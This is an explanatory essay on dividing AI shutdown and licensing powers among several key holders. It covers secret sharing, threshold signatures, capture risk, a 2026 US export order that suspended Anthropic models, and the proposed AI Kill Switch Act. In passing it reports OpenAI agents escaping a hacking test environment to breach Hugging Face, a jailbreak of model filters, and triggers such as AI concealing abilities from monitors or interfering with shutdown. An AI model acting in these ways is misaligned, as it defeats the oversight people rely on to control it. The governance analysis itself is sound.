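# Splitting control of AI oversight powers among several key holders

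## Dividing a power among several key holders

Governments can try to control advanced artificial intelligence (AI) through three oversight powers: licensing the training of AI models or the use of the chips that train them, shutting down running AI systems, and changing the rules that the chips themselves enforce. Supporters want these powers because an AI system might escape its developer's control or help someone do great harm. But anyone who holds one of these powers alone could abuse it. An official who alone grants licences could deny computing power to a disfavoured company. A faction that alone orders shutdowns could switch off systems its opponents rely on, and a state that alone writes chip rules could impose them on data centres on other continents. One proposed remedy is to split each power among several parties so that nobody can use it alone.

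Lawmakers have not always divided the power this way. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a US bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, under which the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a dangerous AI system to slow down or stop "in consultation with" two other senior officials. That wording does not require their consent, so the order would stand even if both objected. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the power was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an emergency. He mostly worries about clumsy regulation, which requiring a second signature would not fix. A second signature would more directly address the complaint in Klaassen and Frazier's *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that lawmakers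 have left "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) suggests distributing the "start switch" for risky training runs among several parties, which might include regulators, independent auditors or an international body. Chips would begin work only when every party had signed the workload. Sastry and colleagues call the idea speculative and think that only extreme scenarios might justify it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty hardware mechanisms and places this one in the least mature category because nobody has built a prototype. Ansari thinks the main obstacle to a power to disable chips remotely is political, since whoever holds it has leverage over every country that uses the chips. The proposals to spread that power across several jurisdictions contain no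 detailed design.

### Keys, signatures and custody

All three powers can use the same cryptographic mechanism, in which a chip or server carries out an instruction only if it has a valid digital signature. To sign an instruction, a person enters it and a very large secret number, the private key, into a formula that produces the signature. Anyone can then use a matching number, the public key, to check that the signature fits both the instruction and the private key. The check fails if even one character of the instruction has changed. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public key.

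Chip designers can fix a public key into a chip's circuits at the factory, as in one design Ansari describes. The chip then accepts instructions from whoever has the matching private key. It cannot check whether that person is the lawful regulator, a thief, or a general who has seized the regulator's building. Control of the power therefore depends on key custody, meaning where the private key is kept and who can get at it.

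*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) describes the tradeoff in storing a key. Keeping it in one well-guarded location is the most secure option, but a single breakdown, death or act of sabotage would then lose it for good. Keeping copies in several places protects against loss but makes theft more likely. Custodians who each hold the whole key must therefore give up some secrecy or some reliability.

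A much older method is the two-person rule, which forbids anyone to perform a sensitive act, or to be alone with a sensitive object, without a second authorized person. It relies on locks, guards and discipline rather than mathematics. Its protection depends on who the two people are. If both are officers under one commander, the rule protects well against a rogue officer but hardly at all against the commander. A dual key is stricter because two separate authorities must consent. Ansari likens shared control of training runs to the two-person rule in nuclear launch procedures, but a scheme whose signatories are rival governments is closer to a dual key.

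A threshold rule, written "k-of-n", lets any k of n key holders act together and gives any smaller group no power. Two-of-two is the strictest rule for a pair, since both holders must agree. Under three-of-five, the group can still act if two holders are absent, and two corrupt holders can't act on their own.

Physical locks are an impractical way to require a minimum number of key holders. Shamir describes a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. Every possible group of five needs a lock that they cannot open but any sixth colleague can. Eleven people can form 462 different groups of five, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. Shamir's scheme replaces each scientist's 252 keys with one number.

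### Splitting a secret number

The scheme rests on a fact from school geometry: two points fix a straight line, and one point does not. Take a secret, 13, and hide it as the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis. Choose the slope at random, say 10, so that the line is f(x) = 13 + 10x. Do all the arithmetic modulo 17, which means dividing by 17 and keeping only the remainder, like a clock with seventeen hours. Then hand out three shares:

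- f(1) = 23, which leaves 6
- f(2) = 33, which leaves 16
- f(3) = 43, which leaves 9

Any two holders can rebuild the secret. Suppose holders 1 and 3 meet. Between x = 1 and x = 3 the line rises from 6 to 9, so its slope is 3 divided by 2. Dividing by 2 modulo 17 is the same as multiplying by 9, because 2 × 9 = 18, which is 1 modulo 17. The slope is therefore 3 × 9 = 27, or 10 modulo 17. The secret is the line's value at x = 0, which is 6 − 10 = −4, or 13 modulo 17.

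Holder 1 has only the share 6. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 6; if the secret were 1, the slope would be 5; and so on through all seventeen candidates. Each candidate fits exactly one line, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so every candidate stays equally likely no matter how much computing power the holder has. For a higher threshold k, the dealer replaces the line with a polynomial of degree k − 1. It takes k points to determine the polynomial, and k − 1 points leave every value of the secret equally likely. Real systems use a far larger modulus, since anyone can try seventeen keys by hand.

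Two refinements in Shamir's paper matter for institutions. The first is that one holder can have several shares. If signing requires three shares, a company might give its president three, each vice-president two and each executive one, so that the president can sign alone. A treaty could weight states in the same way, and any state that held k shares could then act alone. The second is that the dealer can refresh the shares by drawing a new line through the same secret. With slope 4, for instance, the shares become 0, 4 and 8. A thief who stole share 1 before the change and share 3 after it would have 6 and 8, and would compute the wrong secret, 5.

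A split key is vulnerable when it is used. In Shamir's example, a company requires three executives to approve each cheque. Each inserts a magnetic card into a signing machine, which rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. A dishonest executive would need two accomplices. The machine stores no secret, so Shamir saw no need to protect it against inspection. But it briefly holds the whole key, and anyone who had tampered with it beforehand could copy the key during a single use and sign cheques alone from then on. In *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, a study for the US standards agency NIST, Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev (2019) explain that splitting a key protects it in storage, but a conventional signing algorithm needs the whole key as input. A company might accept that risk for cheques, but an attacker would have reason to put far more effort into stealing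 a key that can stop every AI chip of a given make.

### Signing without rebuilding the key

A threshold signature lets the holders jointly produce one ordinary signature without ever bringing the whole key together. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024) specify one widely discussed method, FROST, in RFC 9591, *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*.

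FROST produces Schnorr signatures, in which the signer multiplies the private key by a number derived from the message and some public values, then adds a random one-time number. Suppose the key is 13, as in the earlier example, and the number from the message is 5. Before adding the one-time number, a single signer would compute 13 × 5 = 65, which leaves 14 modulo 17. Holders 1 and 3 can reach the same 14 without either of them learning the key. To rebuild the key, they would add 10 times holder 1's share to 8 times holder 3's share (60 + 72 = 132, which leaves 13). Instead, each holder multiplies their own part by 5 separately. Holder 1 computes 10 × 6 × 5 = 300, which leaves 11, and holder 3 computes 8 × 9 × 5 = 360, which leaves 3. Adding the two results gives 14.

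If the holders sent the 11 and the 3 as they are, anyone could work out the shares, because the multipliers are public. Each holder therefore adds a random one-time number before sending, and the sum of those numbers becomes the random part of the finished signature. In the full protocol, each signer uses two random numbers, which blocks a class of forgeries that worked against earlier schemes. In the first of two rounds, the signers send a coordinator public commitments to their random numbers. In the second, they receive the message and everyone's commitments, and send back their signature shares, which the coordinator adds up without learning any secret. Thechip that checks the finished signature needs only one public key, and the signature looks the same as one from a single signer.

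In the simplest FROST set-up, a trusted dealer generates the whole key, splits it among the holders and deletes the original. A dealer who kept a copy could sign alone, and later signatures would not reveal the copy. The holders can instead generate the key jointly, so that no dealer ever sees it. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check what they are signing, since otherwise they would approve whatever the coordinator sends. Like ordinary Schnorr signatures, FROST would not withstand a large quantum computer, which is a problem for a public key that a manufacturer has fixed into chips with a working life of years.

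Holders can also do without a common key. Each generates a complete private key, and the chip stores all n public keys and checks that at least k valid signatures have arrived. This approach needs no dealer or joint computation, and it leaves a record of who approved, which is valuable when the key holders are public officials. However, separate signatures take more space than a combined one. Blockchain Commons, a group that promotes FROST, considers the protocol's big advantage to be that its signatures add together and take no more space than one. Every chip also has to store the list of holders, so a change of membership means updating every chip.

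With a shared key, the members can change without any change to the chips, because the remaining holders draw fresh shares of the same secret. But enough of the old shares can still be combined to recover that secret. Shamir notes that a departing executive's share disappears only if the executive makes it inaccessible even to himself. If k former regulators all kept their old shares, they could go on signing orders that the chips would accept. Separate signatures avoid this because the chips can remove a former holder's public key from their list of accepted keys, provided the update reaches them.

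### Who can act and who can block

A k-of-n rule lets any k holders act, but it also lets any n − k + 1 holders block action, because their refusal leaves fewer than k. This smallest number able to block is the blocking group. It is three holders under 3-of-5 and only one under 5-of-5, which gives each holder a veto. In 1979 Shamir recommended his scheme for groups of "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", a description that also largely fits the parties to any AI treaty. He warned that giving each member a veto can paralyse the group, and advised choosing k and n so that a large enough majority can act and a large enough minority can block.

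The effect of withholding approval depends on both the threshold and the default state, which is what the system does when no valid approval arrives. Suppose three governments share control of a fleet of AI chips under a 3-of-3 rule, so any order or permission needs all three signatures. If the chips run until they receive a signed order to stop, any one government can prevent a shutdown. If the chips instead stop unless they receive a fresh signed permission, any one government can shut them down by refusing to sign, and it takes all three to keep them running. Changing the default therefore changes who can shut down the chips, even though the threshold and the holders stay the same.

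Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) explains that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips in unknown places that someone has shielded and kept off the internet. Designers therefore have a practical reason to choose chips that need regular permission to run and stop by default when it lapses. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes licences that unlock a fixed amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or slows until its operator gets another. This design solves the problem of hidden chips and, under a unanimity rule, lets any signatory shut chips down by refusing to approve a new licence.

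Permissions to start a training run work in a similar way, but refusal has milder effects. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a version in which chips begin a large training run only after all parties have approved the workload. One refusal delays that run but doesn't affect existing services. If a group blocks a change to the chips' rules, the old rules usually stay in force, which is reassuring if they are sound but dangerous if someone has just found a flaw in them. In all of these arrangements, not responding has the same effect as refusing. Ansari lists unresponsive signatories among the open problems of shared control, and a timeout doesn't solve this problem, because somebody still has to decide what happens when the time runs out.

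### Capture and paralysis

Simple arithmetic can show how much dividing a power helps. Suppose an attacker has a 0.10 probability of capturing each key holder over a year, by bribery, theft or threat, and each holder has a 0.05 probability of being unavailable on the day a signature is needed. Both figures are invented, and we assume for now that what happens to one holder is independent of what happens to the others. The attacker captures the power by controlling at least k of the n holders, and the power is paralysed if at least n − k + 1 holders are unavailable.

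With a single holder, the risk of capture is 10% and the risk of paralysis is 5%. With 3-of-5, an attacker must capture at least three holders. The probabilities of capturing exactly three, four and five are 0.0081, 0.00045 and 0.00001, which add up to about 0.86%. Paralysis requires at least three missing holders and has a probability of about 0.12%. Both risks are lower than with a single holder, which no arrangement of whole keys can achieve. With 5-of-5, the risk of capture falls to 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, but a single missing holder causes paralysis, so that risk rises to 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. The last column of the table adds a 2% chance that a weakness common to all the holders compromises them all at once.

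| Rule | Blocking group | Capture | Paralysis | Capture with a 2% shared weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 1 | 10% | 5% | 11.8% |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2.8% | 0.73% | 4.7% |
| 3-of-3 | 1 | 0.1% | 14.3% | 2.1% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 0.86% | 0.12% | 2.8% |
| 4-of-5 | 2 | 0.046% | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| 5-of-5 | 1 | 0.001% | 22.6% | 2.0% |
| 5-of-9 | 5 | 0.089% | 0.003% | 2.1% |

Unanimity looks even worse if holders controlled by an attacker refuse to sign. The paralysis column counts only absence. If all captured holders also refuse, paralysis rises to about 2.4% under 3-of-5 and about 54% under 5-of-5. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members specialize in these methods, had to void an election in 2025 because one of three trustees lost a key share and the rule required all three.

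If chips stop by default, paralysis among the key holders causes an accidental shutdown. Suppose the chips need a fresh licence every month, with no grace period, and absences are independent from month to month. The chance of at least one accidental shutdown within a year is then about 95% under 5-of-5 and about 1.4% under 3-of-5. Unanimity also makes a deliberate shutdown easier, because an attacker needs to capture only one of the five holders. The chance of that is 41%, against 10% if a single official had kept the key. So a rule chosen to stop one party from seizing control of the chips can make it about four times as likely that one party can turn them off. Critch and Krueger (2020) anticipated a version of this problem in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, where they proposed that institutes give each other partial control over their AI systems. They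 wrote that the arrangement is worth having only if the holders do not shut their parts down so often that the system becomes useless.

The 3-of-5 rule avoids the reversal because acting and blocking both take three holders. The same is true whenever n = 2k − 1, the case Shamir recommended for a robust key. In such a scheme, shutting down the chips takes the same number of holders whether the chips are on or off by default.

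Adding holders does not always help. Brandão and colleagues warn that more shares give an attacker more targets, and that with a low threshold a divided key can be easier to attack than an undivided one. At the same 10% per holder, the probability of capture is about 61% if any two of twenty holders can act. If an attacker can keep stolen shares from one year to the next, the chance that each share has leaked grows to 19% after two years, and the probability of capture under a 3-of-5 rule grows to about 5.1%. Refreshing the shares after the first year and erasing the old ones limits that two-year probability to about 1.7%. This calculation assumes the attacker stole the shares themselves. Refreshing doesn't help against a bribed holder, who will receive the new share too.

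The shared weakness accounts for most of the capture risk. Under 3-of-5, it raises that risk from 0.86% to about 2.8% (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0086). Raising the threshold to 5-of-5 lowers the capture risk only to 2.0%, with a 22.6% risk of paralysis, and no threshold can bring it below 2%. Going from five holders to nine, with a threshold of five, gives 2.1%. Keeping 3-of-5 and halving the shared weakness to 1% gives 1.8%, which is lower than either. Independence therefore matters more than the number of holders. The thefts from the cryptocurrency systems Ronin and Bybit, where attackers got past several keys through common weak points, are a reason to think that 2% is not too pessimistic an estimate.

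Key holders can share technical weaknesses, such as the same signing software, the same supplier of secure hardware, or an administrator with access to all their machines. They can also share legal or political weaknesses, which cryptography cannot fix. For example, if one president can dismiss and replace all five officials who hold keys, dividing the power among them is not much safer than giving it to one official.

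## Who can stop a frontier AI model in 2026

The US Commerce Department, acting alone, has already used a power to shut down frontier AI models, meaning the most capable ones. On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with filters that block dangerous requests. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organizations that defend computer networks. Three days later the department sent Anthropic a letter, and that night the company switched both versions off for every customer.

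### The letter of 12 June

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, required the company, "until further notice", to apply for a licence before exporting either model to any country or giving any "foreign person" access, wherever that person was. The operative sentence, which appears in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), did not order a shutdown. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and that the restriction covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too.

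The letter reversed the default for foreign customers. Anthropic had been free to serve them unless somebody forbade it, but from that Friday evening it needed signed permission. The company could not separate them from its other customers, so the letter led to a worldwide shutdown, although Lutnick had not ordered one. The models stayed off as long as the government did nothing.

The legal basis was thin. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the letter as an "is informed" notice, which the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that runs export controls, uses to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence. The bureau had used such notices before to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), nobody had previously used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Lutnick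 cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in certain countries and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. He said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report published in Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), but the restriction covered all foreign nationals.

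It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. A customer sends a request and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work. The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can collect a model's answers in bulk and train a copy on them, which engineers call distillation. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, this reply is weak, because engineers can also, with difficulty, work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rule on releases to foreigners exempts finished programs. Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter became public, thought the authority plausible on its face. But he pointed out that in January the House had passed a bill to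 bring remote access under export controls, which would hardly have been needed if existing law clearly covered it. One company sued on 23 June.

No second authority had to agree to the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for the bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law required no such review (S&P Global, 2026). Members of Congress learned of the order after it had taken effect. Four of them, two from each party, had no means of blocking it but wrote to Lutnick on 18 June, asking him to explain his legal authority, technical evidence and review process (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026).

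The two sides still disagree about whether the shutdown was justified. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI official, gave the government's account. He said a trusted partner had shown officials a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's filters, that could make a cyber weapon work. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and revealed minor flaws. In later tests, Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working attack in the report. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

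A required second signature might have forced someone to examine this evidence before the order was issued, but only if the signer was independent. The Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export control, so he would presumably have consented if the law had required it. Rozenshtein reports that some observers suspected a grudge because the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, but he does not settle whether they were right.

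Lutnick also controlled how the suspension ended. On 26 June he wrote, "I have determined that appropriate safeguards are in place", and let selected partners use Mythos again. The Washington Examiner obtained the letter for *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. In it, Lutnick also reserved the right to change the licence requirements later. He withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, in a post reproduced in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable returned worldwide the next day.

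In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company had promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warnings about jailbreaks. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were very strong. The technical check therefore came from within the same department that had issued the order.

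The government can also influence AI companies without issuing an order. Later in June, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the administration's request, though it complied under protest. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, attributes this influence to voluntary agreements that let government experts examine models early. A rule requiring two signatures on a shutdown order would not apply to such a request.

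### What the AI Kill Switch Act would change

Congressman Ted Lieu was one of the four members who wrote to Lutnick. Five weeks later, he and Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act. In the bill's launch statement, Lieu complained that Commerce had had to "awkwardly use an export law". The bill would replace that use of export law with a power written for the purpose.

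The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. If officials count each model separately, a model released in June would not be covered until January at the earliest, because it has no revenue from the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security could close that gap, because the bill gives the Secretary the considerable power to rewrite both definitions every year.

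Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to do four things:

- stop a model from answering requests
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use
- shut it down

When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary must consider a graduated scheme that starts with milder steps. A company might slow the model, cut its computing power, disable one capability, or move services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider whether such steps could disrupt critical infrastructure.

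For an emergency order, the Secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. One kind is unintended conduct by a system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The other kinds, which have no minimum harm, include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a system's concealment of its abilities or actions from a monitor, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The last would be the most useful to an official looking for a pretext, since almost any misbehaving software does something its developer did not intend. The order must be proportionate to the incident, but the Secretary also makes the first judgment about proportionality.

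Under the bill's emergency section, a credible risk can trigger the graduated measures that companies must be able to take, but the Secretary can give orders only after an incident. This is narrower than the account given by one of the bill's supporters, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who described the bill as letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk".

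The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which experts deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Lieu presented the bill as an answer to the Fable affair and to a breach in July, when OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. The bill does not list a jailbreak by a human user as a trigger, although a Secretary might argue that a jailbroken model in a high-stakes setting was disobeying its developer. On a plain reading, the new power might therefore have covered neither event.

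### Consultation and consent

The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Neither of those two could stop an order, so in threshold terms the Secretary is a single key holder with two advisers. Consultation still brings in people who may know that a hospital network depends on the model, or that a foreign service is behind the incident, and it creates witnesses. If the Secretary skipped it, the company would have an argument in court.

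If the bill required consent, the rule would become 3-of-3. Under the opening section's invented figures, that rule would fail about 14% of the time because someone was absent, which is a serious drawback in an emergency. Requiring consent would also do little to protect against a president who wanted to misuse the power, since he appoints all three officials and can dismiss them.

Under the bill, independent review comes only after the Secretary has issued an order. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Under British surveillance law, by contrast, a judge reviews most warrants before they take effect. The Secretary must report each order to Congress,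 but the bill sets no deadline for the report. It also sets no expiry date for orders and no conditions for switching a system back on, so a company would need the Secretary or a court to let it run its model again.

In practice, a shutdown also depends on the company. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill would give Homeland Security no direct access to a developer's servers and no switch of its own. After an order, the company itself must slow or stop the model, preserve its weights and records, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. Officials can then verify this by audit or inspection. After a hearing, a company that refused could be fined up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. For a company that just met the revenue test, earning about $1.4 million a day from its system, the maximum fine would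 be nearly fifteen times its daily revenue from that system. The company can therefore delay a shutdown, but it has no legal right to veto one. Chips that stop working without a fresh licence would remove its ability to delay.

Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November 2026 that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats had elected Lieu their caucus chair eight days earlier, and he wanted a vote before the end of the year. A competing bill on oversight of frontier developers, the FRONTIER Act from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would, as introduced, bar states from adding new duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan later circulated an outline that would let states keep stricter laws. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum, which would let several governments regulate the same developer.

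### Is one clear authority better?

Supporters of the bill mostly argue that someone must be able to stop a dangerous system. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI points out that no law currently guarantees that a company can turn its own model off. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the power to a car's brakes, which let people drive faster. Lieu cites a poll in which 86% of voters favoured requiring a shutdown capability. That figure measures support for companies having an off switch, and we can infer little from it about whether voters want one cabinet secretary to decide when companies must use it.

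The stronger case for H.R. 9917 is that its limits make the power it grants easier to challenge than the one Lutnick improvised in June, even if a single person holds both. Lutnick's letter relied on a contested reading of export law, named no standard that Anthropic could meet, and came with no set route of appeal. The bill lists the triggers for using its power, requires a proportionate response, and sends disputes to a named court.

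Adam Thierer, who fears the power would be misused, also doubts that it would work. He told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. The Hugging Face breach partly supports his doubt. Hugging Face stopped the intruders without knowing where they came from, and Perez notes that OpenAI needed another four days to trace them to its own agents. Until then, a Secretary would not have known which company to order to act. When officials do know, as they did in June, the model can be off within hours. Thierer also worries that companies would treat the government's minimum as a safe level and stop competing to do better.

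The text of the bill on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. This counts against the concern, which Reason also reports, that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident.

The Trump administration has resisted a general licensing system. In an executive order of 2 June on advanced AI, the president stated that its section on frontier models did not authorize mandatory licences or advance approval for developing new models. Ten days later, his Commerce Secretary imposed a licence requirement on one company's models. The two actions do not formally contradict each other, because the order concerns development and the requirement concerns foreign access. But companies now face a licensing power that officials disavow as policy and still use in individual cases.

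Some supporters of a government stop power want someone else to hold it. Shortly before the letter arrived, Amodei had argued that government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found too dangerous, with protections against political favouritism. An article in War on the Rocks proposes a new statutory agency with emergency powers and safeguards against capture. Both proposals address the decision-maker's independence more directly than adding a cabinet colleague would.

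### Who could have stopped the systems that did harm

Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, tried to measure how often anyone stops an AI system that is doing harm. He had two language models from rival labs independently classify about 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, using rules he set in advance. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after exclusions.

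Perez then asked whether a stop had been possible in those cases and what was missing. With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, somebody usually had a practical means of intervening, but nobody had clear legal authority to use it. The means itself was usually missing with vehicles, robots and AI agents that act on their own. Stops were still more common among more autonomous systems, which is consistent with this finding because it covers only the cases in which no stop happened.

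These figures need caution because two language models that learned from much of the same text can agree and both be wrong. The same kind of shared weakness undermines a group of key holders. Incidents stopped in the first minute may never reach a public database, so 80% is probably too high an estimate for all AI failures. Most deepfakes and biased scores also have little to do with shutting down a frontier model. The study supports the claim that legal authority is often unclear when AI does harm, but it cannot show that a national shutdown power would have helped.

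Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found seven with binding requirements about stopping a system. None of the forty fully explained how to coordinate a stop or when operation may resume. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and requires organizations using them to suspend use when they see certain risks. On his reading, the Act does not specify who may order a suspension or on what evidence. He found no AI-specific instrument in American law that lets anyone halt a running system.

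Perez's remedy is the opposite of a dual key, because any one of several parties could act alone. He wants the ability to stop an agent at every site where somebody could halt it, plus a public emergency power over the underlying computing infrastructure. That guards against one switch failing or one official being asleep, but it makes unjustified stops more likely. It doesn't guarantee action either, as Perez's own example of the simplest stop, the red button on an escalator, shows. In February 2026 a man lay trapped at the foot of an escalator near Boston for more than twenty minutes while passengers who could have pressed the button walked past, and he died ten days later.

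### Two approvals inside a company

Companies use two-person rules mainly to protect a model's weights from theft or tampering. The usual reference for such rules is dual authorization, control AC-3(2) in NIST's catalogue of security controls. Under it, a computer system carries out a sensitive command only after two authorized people approve. NIST suggests rotating the duty among staff to reduce the risk of collusion. It also advises organizations to weigh the risk of requiring two approvals when public or environmental safety calls for an immediate response.

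The SL5 Standard of May 2026 recommends dual authorization for model weights at AI developers that face the most capable state attackers, but this does not show that any laboratory follows the recommendation. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had put in place two-party authorization for access to model weights. Even if that is accurate, it is a two-person rule rather than a dual key, because both approvers work for Anthropic.

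Much less is public about who inside a laboratory can stop a model. Perez compared the safety frameworks of the leading developers and found none that provides for halting a model already in operation. Anthropic could do it, since it withdrew two models within hours on a Friday night, but it did not name the person who gave the instruction in either of its statements, or mention whether a second person had to approve. NIST's warning suggests different rules for copying a model's weights and for halting the model. Copying the weights can wait for a second approver, because a delay does little harm and a stolen copy cannot be recovered. Halting a model that is attacking another company's servers may not be able to wait, and if one employee halts it by mistake, the company can switch it back on.

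## American nuclear weapons: one person decides, several carry out

Ever since it built nuclear weapons, the United States has had to choose between requiring a second approval and being able to respond quickly, and it has chosen differently at different levels. The president alone decides whether to use the weapons. The officers who launch the land-based missiles work in pairs, and no pair can launch a missile by itself. Researchers who cite nuclear command as a precedent for dividing control of AI take their examples from the lower level, where people check that an order is genuine but have no say in whether it is wise.

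The president's power to order the use of nuclear weapons, which officials call sole authority, began partly as a limit on the military. *All the King's Weapons*, a report for the Federation of American Scientists (Knight-Boyle, 2025), shows that President Harry Truman had little part in the order to bomb Hiroshima. The directive of July 1945 cited the approval of the Secretary of War and the Army Chief of Staff, and the air commander could choose among four cities depending on the weather. Knight-Boyle thinks this exclusion probably helped persuade Truman that August to take control of any further use. In 1948 the National Security Council made it policy that the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and the Defense Department reaffirmed the policy in 2024. President John F. Kennedy saw no logic in the arrangement, and said of the president in 1962 that "history had given him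 this power."

### From the president to the missile

According to the Congressional Research Service, if sensors detect an incoming attack, the president joins an emergency conference with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military leaders, who explain the situation and the options. The president can pick a prepared war plan from the "football", a case that a military aide always keeps nearby. The president then uses codes on a card, the "biscuit", to prove to Pentagon officials that the order is from the president. Nobody at the conference has to agree with the order, and neither the generals nor Congress can overrule it. General Mark Milley, then chairman, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" but not in the chain of command.

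The card keeps the secret in one place, so it has the weakness that Shamir described. President Bill Clinton reportedly lost his codes for months. After Ronald Reagan was shot in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card still in them, and the FBI recovered it from the trash.

Officers must obey only lawful orders, so in principle one of them could refuse. The Congressional Research Service thinks that doubts about legality would more likely lead to discussion and a changed order than to a refusal. *The President and the Bomb* (Betts and Waxman, 2018) recounts that when Senator Ben Cardin asked Robert Kehler, a former head of the command that runs the nuclear forces, what would happen next if a commander objected, Kehler replied, "Well, I don't know."

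The order then goes to the Minuteman III missile crews in underground launch centres. *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article by Wiese, describes their procedure. They first enable the missile with a code, a step that one officer compares to cocking a pistol. The two officers in the centre, each using both hands, then turn a key and three other switches at the same time. This sends the missile one "launch vote", and it needs two votes from two separate crews to launch.

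| Step | Who acts | How many must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Decide to launch | President | One |
| Authenticate the order | Pentagon officials | None: they check who sent it |
| Pass on the order | Strategic Command | None: they must implement a valid order |
| Cast one launch vote | Two officers in a launch centre | Both |
| Launch the missile | Two separate crews | Two crews, so four officers |

In the last step, the crews act as key holders under a low threshold. Suppose five centres can reach a given missile. Any two crews can launch it, so a refusal works only if at least four crews withhold their votes. A crew's vote requires both of its officers, so four officers in two centres could launch the missile if they had the code, while four officers in four different centres could block a launch.

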